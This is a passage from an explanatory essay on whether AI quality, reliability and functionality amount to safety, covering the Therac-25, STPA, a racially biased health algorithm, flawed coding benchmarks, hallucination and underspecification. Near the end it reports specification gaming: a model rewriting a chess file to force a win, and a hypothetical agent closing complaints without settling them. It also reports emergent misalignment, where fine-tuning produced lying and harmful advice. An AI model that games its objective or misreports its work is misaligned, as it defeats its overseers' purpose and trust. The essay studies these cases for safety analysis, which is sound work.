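All these remedies come after the harm, so the authors also want companies to assess what their systems can do, and report it honestly, before mass deployment. The Therac-25 went on sale without the FDA's full approval procedure because AECL only had to show that it was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a machine already on the market. Buyers can ask for evidence as well. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students took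 in the United Kingdom, and classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results, and started cancelling visas before it had an expert opinion. Later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent, which would mean about 340 to 10,000 false accusations if applied to the invalid results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also puts function first in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance that it is now revising. The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), makes "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthy AI and the base for the other characteristics, such as safety, transparency and fairness. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. "Reliable" means much the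 same as it does in ISO/IEC's list of product characteristics. A tenant-screening tool that reports somebody else's arrest record is untrustworthy even if it shows clearly where the record came from.

NIST makes a more modest claim than Raji and colleagues. It calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, and says that people must use judgement to choose measures of quality and decide what score is good enough. It also wants testers to consider that some failures do more harm than others, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

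### Who decides whether a system works

That need for judgement raises the objection that a system works only in relation to somebody's purpose. Raji and colleagues concede that different people can expect different things from a product, and they find fault with three definitions of functionality. They object to fitness for the intended use because some intended uses are impossible, to living up to the seller's claims because a seller's specification may not solve the problem, and to meeting the expectations of everyone affected because that would bring in the whole of AI ethics. They offer the taxonomy in place of a definition and reply that claims about performance are still often easier to test than claims about values.

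The reply is convincing when people share a purpose, as they did with the Therac-25, but weaker when they do not. Indiana's automated welfare system increased denials of applications by 54 per cent. Raji and colleagues count this as a failure, but an official who wanted to spend less on welfare might count it as a success. Similarly, a voice test that catches more exam cheats will usually also accuse more honest students, and how many false accusations are acceptable is a question of values. Raji and colleagues say that such design choices are normative, so at least part of the dispute they hoped to postpone recurs within the class of engineering failures.

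Another worry is that a focus on function may legitimise a system that should not exist. If campaigners oppose police facial recognition because it misidentifies people, a vendor can respond with a more accurate product, and people may then treat a certificate of accuracy as permission to use it everywhere. Raji and colleagues can reply that they call functionality a "necessary first step", and that someone must still weigh the harms and benefits of a system that works. They also describe a class of impossible tasks, which critics can use to reject some projects outright rather than ask for improvements.

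This answer is logically good, but in political debate, people who have spent years arguing about error rates may find it hard to switch to other objections once errors become rare. Proof of failure does not always stop a project either. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

### The argument applied to general-purpose models

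Most of the systems in the 2022 paper had one job, such as detecting fraud or matching faces. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, summarise a medical consultation or write a program, so it is harder to say what counts as working. The paper also called fears of losing control over AI "extremely premature", on the grounds that AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. Models have become far more capable since then, so examples from before 2022 no longer settle whether those fears are premature.

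In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, extended the argument to large models. It cites Raji and colleagues to support the claim that AI systems often fail at even basic tasks, but a collection of failures from 2012 to 2021 is poor evidence about later models. The institute itself argues that the flaws of large models are "features, not bugs". A language model produces statistically likely text, so it would sometimes produce falsehoods even if its training data contained no mistakes. Whisper, an OpenAI transcription tool that doctors use in consultations, often produces whole passages of made-up text during silences. The institute makes similar points about models leaking private training data and attacks getting past their safeguards.

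If that is right, some uses of these models count as impossible tasks rather than engineering failures, because no repair would make the model safe for a job in which it must never invent anything. But the argument shows only that the error rate cannot reach zero. The institute accepts that the rate can be reduced, though this takes more computing and makes the model less able to generalise. A doctor who reads every transcript might manage with one invented sentence in 10,000, but not with one in ten.

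The institute also objects that AI mostly benefits companies rather than workers or the public, and that its use is often coercive. Both objections would still apply if the models stopped making mistakes, so malfunction is only part of the institute's case.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether AI works without specifying a product and a task. NIST likewise defines validity in terms of a "specific intended use". A hospital can test whether a transcription tool is accurate enough for patients' records, even if nobody can test whether the model behind it works in general.

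## The case that a correct and predictable system can still do harm

A hospital that runs such a test learns how often the tool is wrong. Safety engineers and some critics of AI think this error rate leaves out much of the danger, because systems that do exactly what their specifications require also harm people. Parts that each work correctly can cause an accident together. An accurate system can have the wrong target or serve a bad purpose, and a capable one can reach its objective in a way that defeats the point of setting it.

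### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, makes the engineering argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines reliability much as ISO/IEC does, but defines safety as the absence of accidents (unplanned and unacceptable losses). A part with dangerous requirements can therefore cause an accident without failing.

Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so more reliable software would not have prevented the crash. The designers had not accounted for every way in which the two could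 interact, and Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, or unreliable but safe. Leveson describes a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. In the 2016 thread *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers compared two imaginary programs. The first does its job in only 80 runs out of 100 but never harms anyone when it fails. The second is 99 per cent reliable but kills 0.2 people per run on average, or 20 in 100 runs. A buyer who looked only at reliability would choose the second program.

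Engineers sometimes have to give up some safety to get more reliability, or the reverse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because the pressure is higher. A machine that shuts itself down at the first sign of trouble protects people but gets less work done.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the argument to AI. The title refers to the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart. They say that AI developers routinely confuse properties of a model, such as its results on tests of accuracy, bias or "alignment", with the safety of the system that contains it. They consider good results necessary but say these do not establish safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, likewise contrasts the dominant technical understanding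 of AI safety with Leveson's.

One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's record in the tanker was poor evidence that it would be safe in a different aircraft with different crews.

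The Mars lander shows that accidents without failures are possible, but not that they are common. Leveson has written that nearly all serious accidents involving software over twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe (2022) quotes this claim in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* but gives no figures. The Therac-25 is an exception, since coding errors killed its patients. The number of accidents without failures also depends on how people define a failure. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a case in which investigators found no specific component failure, yet they also mention design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored. If a badly designed part counts as a faulty one, there are far fewer accidents in which everything worked.

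### Looking for hazards instead of failures

Leveson developed a method for finding such accidents in advance, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe four steps. With hindsight, one can apply them to the Mars lander:

1. Analysts list the people with a stake in the system, what they value and which losses they want to avoid. The main loss here is the spacecraft. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as having the engines off while the craft is still high above the ground.
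2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. The software controls the engines, and the signals from the legs tell it when the craft has landed.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller can give a wrong command, omit a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Shutting down the engines is unsafe if it happens too early.
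4. They look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe action. In one of them, the legs send a signal as they unfold and the software takes it for a landing.

The analysts can then write a constraint, for example that the software must ignore the legs until the craft is close to the ground. They can do all this without assuming that any part breaks.

An older technique, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), starts from the functions of each part and how each function can go wrong. Analysts give every possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiply them. A failure scored 9, 2 and 5 gets 90 and takes priority over one that gets 40. The lander's leg signals might never have received a score, because they were normal behaviour, not failures. Leveson considers FMEA inappropriate for safety analysis for this reason, although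 it remains useful for making parts reliable.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies to find out whether either technique could help with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees' jobs involved such risks. The researchers spent about five minutes introducing each technique and about ten minutes discussing it. They used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA.

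Participants liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. One product manager noticed that sociologists tend to think about harm and engineers about failure, and STPA gives them a common starting point. But participants found it hard to decide where a system ends, especially for harms such as environmental damage. They also doubted that either technique would suit a large language model, which has no single use to analyse. Another product manager said the techniques were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person.

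These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and nobody in the study tried STPA on a real system. Rismani and colleagues call for case studies and tests. NASA's space programme and the aviation and nuclear industries have used the method, but engineers in those fields usually know what the system is for and where people will use it.

Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to a harmful risk classification system that the Dutch authorities used in the childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongfully accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many of the families went deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In Leveson's terms, an authority that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process. Dobbe argues that the Dutch system acted on illegitimate inputs,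 had no safeguards, and included no model of what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health.

The accusations were false, so the case also supports the view that AI harms people when it does not work. Dobbe's analysis extends to what happens after a mistake. If the designers had treated a family's ruin as a loss to avoid, they would have had a reason to require a proper way to contest the accusation. However, Dobbe worked backwards from a known disaster, as one can with the Mars lander, and a hazard is much easier to find after it has hurt somebody.

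STPA also assumes that the system should exist. Rismani and colleagues point out that neither technique can determine whether a technology is good for society. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Analysts could make it slightly safer, but this would not address the concerns of people who object to machines classifying gender at all.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

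Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

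The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. The algorithm did not use race. It took a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted the total cost of care in the next.

It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In the notation of Obermeyer and colleagues, a risk score R is unbiased with respect to an outcome Y if

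E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs on average, but the Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

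The two results are compatible because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The average difference is $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, job and childcare problems that make it harder to see a doctor, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

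Suppose two women have the same four conditions, but one will cost $1,801 less next year because she has trouble getting to a clinic. A perfect predictor of cost would give her the lower score. A more accurate algorithm would therefore not help her, and one that made random errors might even give her a better chance of a place.

To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

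They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. For each one, they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
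| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three could seem like sensible ways to find patients who need help, and they predict each outcome about equally well. But the third selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own data and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They did not have to change the training method or the other data.

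Human judgement had corrected much less. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent who would have been if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Some of the Finnish developers relied on doctors to catch what their software missed, but the hospital's doctors saw only patients whom the algorithm had already ranked, and their decisions barely changed the result.

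### A fair system with a monstrous purpose

The manufacturer could fix its algorithm because everyone could agree that the programme should help sick people. A better label does not help if a system's purpose is wrong. Keyes and colleagues make this point in *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire about a system that selects elderly people to be turned into food.

In the satire, a company called Logan-Nolan Industries responds to an ageing population and a shortage of farmland by rendering old people into a nutrient slurry, which goes into products such as hash browns under the brand name Grandmash. At first the company pays volunteers' families, but it soon runs out of volunteers and automates the selection. It takes photographs of people who fall below a "connectivity threshold", and a computer vision system picks out those who look older than 60.

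The satire treats this as a problem of making an algorithm fair and accountable. A quality engineer could also help. If the system sometimes mistakes a tired man of 50 for a man of 65, more training data might save him, but it would also stop the system from missing a youthful woman of 70. Equal error rates for every ethnic group would only spread the killing evenly. Publishing the rule would make the system predictable to the people it governs, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted from a bank's loan model.

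A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), mocks attempts to make language models serve the values of many groups instead of one. It notes that one society might choose to mulch the elderly while others prefer to mulch women or immigrants, and offers a model called ValueMulch that can be steered towards any of these values. Consulting more people does not prevent harm if they can only influence who dies.

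No company has built such a system, and the satire works because readers already agree that the system's purpose is evil. Real disputes are harder because people disagree about the purpose itself, such as whether the police should use facial recognition at all. The satire does not settle those disputes, but it does refute the idea that a system must be acceptable if it is accurate, fair and open to inspection.

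### Satisfying the letter of an objective

In the hospital, people chose the wrong target and the algorithm met it. A more capable system may also meet its target in a way its designers never considered. AI researchers call this specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose.

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025), a study from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, shows that a system can follow the wording of an instruction without serving its purpose. The researchers gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against a chess program that was far too strong for them. A file on the computer held the position of the pieces. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the file so that its opponent was hopelessly behind, and the chess program resigned.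 The model had won, as instructed, but the result didn't show how well it played chess.

Fixing a system's errors can increase the harm it does if its objective stays the same. Suppose an insurer tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent can settle a complaint or just mark it as closed. In every 100 complaints, it tries to close 30 without settling them, but 20 of these attempts fail and the complaints stay open, so 10 customers lose out. If engineers fix the failures without changing the objective, 30 customers lose out. The clerk who used to notice the failed attempts also no longer sees any.

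If a system pursues a wrong objective, fewer mistakes in carrying out its plan make things worse. But a model that made fewer mistakes about what the insurer meant would do less harm, and greater capability might also reduce those mistakes. The argument is conditional because researchers disagree about whether capable models fail mainly by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving incoherently.

Dobbe has a related worry about the objective function, the formula that developers use to score a model's output during training. It reduces many dangerous situations to a single number without describing any of them, so a better score makes those situations less likely but never rules them out. He wants engineers to add safeguards outside the model. For the chess experiment, that could mean making the file read-only. This is easy to do and would stop that particular trick, but only if someone anticipates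 it.

### The reply that ethics is validation

A quality engineer can accept all these cases but deny that they reveal a limit of quality, because engineers have always had to check systems against users' needs (validation) as well as against specifications (verification). On this view, the lander's software passed verification but should have failed validation, because NASA needed the engines to run until the craft was on the ground. The hospital's tool should have failed validation too, because it found patients with high costs when the hospital needed to find sick ones. Implied needs count towards quality even if nobody writes them down.

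Fowler and Pierce similarly argue in *Safety Engineering* that safety engineering is a particular viewpoint on systems engineering and should not be considered "special and different". They blame the narrow belief that safety is fundamentally about reliability on common practice, which standards in some industries have encouraged. If they are right, Leveson's criticism applies to engineers who do only part of their job.

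Kroll and colleagues are less confident in validation. They say that it, like verification, evaluates components against a specification and generally doesn't show how the whole system will behave in real use. Their idea of validation is narrower than the quality engineer's. If validation means checking the complete system against what people need, an engineer who tests the legs, software and engines together is validating the lander. But Kroll and colleagues are right that such tests depend on anticipating the conditions of use, and nobody can check every situation in which people might use a chatbot.

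The reply is strongest when a system uses the wrong proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect validated the health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. They found the gap and helped to close most of it with a new label. The manufacturer had enough data to repeat the analysis, so it could presumably have found the problem itself.

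Even here, the result of validation depends on whose need the engineer checks. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. One aim of the programme was to save money, and the patients ranked highest by the cost-trained algorithm accounted for more of the total cost than those ranked highest by the alternatives. A health system that wanted only to find expensive patients could have validated the biased algorithm and found that it met that need.

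### People whose needs the customer does not share

Unlike the patients, who used the hospital, the neighbours of Leveson's chemical plant do not buy its products, operate its equipment or work there, so a company that asks its customers what they need will not hear about the fumes. Leveson addresses this by distinguishing requirements from constraints. Requirements, such as producing chemicals, come from an organisation's mission. Constraints, such as not poisoning the neighbours, limit how it may pursue that mission.

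Quality standards have moved in the same direction. The safety characteristic that ISO/IEC added in 2023 covers bystanders as well as customers, so the fumes would count as a quality defect. But it leaves out unequal treatment and humiliation, so it does not require engineers to consider a family on a street where software sends more police patrols, or a person whose gender a machine gets wrong.

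Validation also gives no clear answer when people's needs conflict. If the hospital's programme has a fixed number of places, each patient admitted because of a new label takes a place from someone else. In the simulation, the researchers had a good reason to prefer one patient over another because she was sicker. Other cases offer no such common measure. Air traffic controllers can handle more flights if they let aircraft fly closer together, which suits passengers who want to travel but increases the risk for everyone on board. Engineers can calculate how much risk each extra flight adds, but they can't determine from that figure how much is acceptable.

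The reply fails completely when the purpose is illegitimate. Logan-Nolan Industries needs a steady supply of old people, and a thorough validation would confirm that its system provides one. To reject the system, an engineer needs a standard that does not come from the customer, such as the law or a moral principle. Leveson accepts that the best way to enforce a safety constraint may be not to build something, and observes that the surest way to avoid detonating a nuclear bomb by accident is not to build it. But building a bomb may be wrong even if it never goes off by accident, and accident prevention does little to settle that question.

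STPA does somewhat better than asking the customer, since it begins with everyone who could suffer a loss, but somebody still has to decide who those people are. Analysts who spoke only to Logan-Nolan's managers might list food shortages as the loss to avoid and omit the deaths of the people in the slurry. Dobbe acknowledges that such methods always impose power relationships, and he wants vulnerable people to have a say when others design the system and its safeguards.

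Including critics in the discussion may not be enough. Before the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need protection and real influence over decisions, and that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive.

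## The case that machine learning defeats the usual methods of quality assurance

An organisation that listens to its critics still needs a way to find out whether they are right about its software. Quality assurance is the work of checking that a product meets its requirements. For ordinary programs this mostly means writing a specification, testing against it and repairing what fails. Engineers rarely spell out what these methods assume, but for the alarm clock app it comes to this:

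| Assumption | In the alarm app |
|---|---|
| A specification exists | the text requires the alarm to ring at the set time |
| Testers can tell whether an output is right | they look at a clock |
| Passing tests is evidence of good behaviour in use | an alarm that rings in the office will ring in a bedroom |
| Faults and repairs are local | correcting the clock-change code leaves the snooze button alone |
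| Engineers can do enough testing | the app has few functions, and a failure is rarely a disaster |

Machine learning weakens all five. Ordinary software doesn't always satisfy them either, so the case is stronger for some than for others.

### A specification made of examples

Suppose a car maker wants software that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair and is unclear about a cyclist pushing her bicycle. The team can settle such cases, but nobody knows how to write the rule for recognising a pedestrian in an image, so the company pays people to mark the pedestrians in a collection of images. Their labels give the right answer only for those images. If no image shows a man carrying a mattress, a tester has no document that specifies how the software should treat him, although any driver would know he is a pedestrian.

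Instead of a full specification, engineers can write explicit statements of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call these contracts in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The usual test, on images the company kept out of training, supports a contract about average performance on images from the same source. The team can add others, such as a requirement that the software still detect a person when the picture gets darker. But each contract covers one kind of change, which somebody has to think of in advance.

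Plenty of ordinary software also has a vague specification or none, but there a programmer fills the gaps. Someone who has to decide what the alarm does during a phone call writes the decision into the code, where a colleague can read it and object. In a trained model, the response to the man with the mattress results from numbers the algorithm adjusted during training, and the team may not know what that response is until a car encounters him.

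### When the answer key is wrong

A test oracle is anything a tester can use to check whether an output is correct. A clock is enough for the alarm app. OpenAI found serious flaws in two of the best-known coding tests for AI models, even though programming should be one of the easier skills to test, because testers can run the code a model writes and see what happens.

The first test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a fix. It passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the remaining problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently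 solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests rejected any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name the model could only guess. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but the programmer who wrote the original fix had repaired three at once, and the tests checked all three.

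The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the audit does not show that most of the benchmark is flawed. The 82 bad problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, so a programmer who failed only those would score 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Much of their remaining shortfall may therefore have come from the testers' mistakes rather than a lack of skill.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote word for word a programmer's comment from one of the fixes.

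OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

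Some of these flaws raise the models' scores. The engineers found that for 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of flawed tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on flawed tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

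Bad oracles are an old problem. An overly strict test did little harm when the programmers who wrote these tests used them, because they were checking one particular change and could discuss it with each other. OpenAI, by contrast, uses scores based on such tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Memorised answers are a new problem, since an ordinary program cannot pass a test by having read about it. Many things that language models produce also have no quick oracle. For example, somebody has to listen to a medical consultation to check a summary of it.

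### Grading that rewards guessing

A test whose answer key has no errors can still do harm if developers train models to score well on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and the paper traces them to both training and grading. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI.

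In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the text in a very large collection. One might blame hallucinations on mistakes in that text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained in the usual way would produce errors even if the text had none. They compare producing true statements with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid. The test for this task consists half of valid statements and half of random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that

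error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible but false ones. For a birthday, |E| is 364, so that term is tiny. δ measures how badly the model is calibrated at the chosen probability. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. If a model cannot tell a person's real birthday from a false one, it misclassifies about half the statements, and the formula puts its error rate close to 1.

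Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This supports the AI Now Institute's point that a language model would sometimes produce falsehoods even if its training data contained no mistakes.

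Developers could then teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. A typical benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, including SWE-bench, are scored this way.

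They propose to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should admit that it doesn't know. Under the present rules it does better by hiding its doubt, and users lose the signal that would let them predict its failures.

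Other researchers doubt that better grading could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this account alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, which grading then amplifies. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for purely pretrained models. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

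The two sides seem to define hallucination differently. If every departure from the truth counts, "I don't know" is a hallucination. If only false claims count, the database system is a valid counterexample, though few people would pay for it. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite work showing that a model which goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Neither proof addresses how often a model can decline to answer before doctors stop using it, which is the useful question for a hospital.

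A more practical objection is that human raters, like benchmarks, reward bluffing. Developers train models on these raters' preferences, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale* adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. New scoring rules for benchmarks may achieve little while raters keep rewarding the same habits. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under binary grading, but their proof can't show how much of a real model's hallucination comes from benchmarks.

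### Equal scores, different behaviour

Testers usually judge a model on data that the developers set aside at random before training. The result is good evidence about further data of the same kind, but it may no longer apply under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data in training and testing. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were in the test images too, so they raised the model's score, but the model could not rely on them for a patient whom no doctor had examined yet.

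Anyone who knew about the ink could have foreseen this problem, because using the ink would have helped any model trained on those images make accurate predictions. D'Amour and colleagues are more interested in failures that vary between models. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The developers get one of these models more or less by chance, and testing it on held-out data does not show how it differs from the others.

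They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. In the first weeks almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only that difference can be estimated from the data. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 5. Both pairs of values fit the early data, but the standard equations predict a peak with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second. In their own simulation, peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

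To look for the same effect in practice, they trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times on the same images with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which sets things like the model's starting numbers. They then tested all fifty models on ordinary images, altered images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
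|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The falling averages show distribution shift, and the growing spread shows underspecification. A model's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. The models also made different mistakes. On ObjectNet, pairs of models gave different answers for 51 per cent of the images on average, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

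For a buyer, the fall from 76 to 20 per cent on pixelated images matters far more than a spread of 2.4 points, since all fifty models would be useless there. The medical experiments are closer to a real decision. The researchers trained ten models to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the models again differed only in their random starting point. Their results varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two models with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could not have known from the usual tests which model's confidence figures to trust.

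Ten models for skin conditions also differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. The variation looked systematic for one skin type but could have been chance for another, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. The models tested date from 2020. When the researchers repeated the image test with a larger model trained on more data, the spread fell to 0.8 points on pixelated images but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

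Ordinary programs also fail in conditions that nobody tested, as the Therac-25 did when an operator typed quickly. But two copies of the same program contain the same fault, and an engineer who knows where to look can find it in the code. The fifty image classifiers had the same code and the same data, and differed only in millions of numbers set during training.

### Repairs that spread

When an engineer corrects the alarm app's clock-change code, she can usually work out which other parts of the program use it. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues studied the cost of maintaining machine learning systems. They concluded, according to Nascimento and colleagues, that these systems have all the maintenance problems of other software and some of their own. Engineers use the slogan "changing anything changes everything" for one of these additional problems.

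If the sleep model does badly for people with restless legs, the company can add recordings of such people and train it again. Retraining adjusts the same numbers that the model uses for everybody else, so there is no separate repaired part for the company to examine. The new version may work better for people with restless legs and on average, but start waking some users from deep sleep.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without being asked to and without saying so. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical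 advice in conversations unrelated to programming, while versions trained on secure code did not. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

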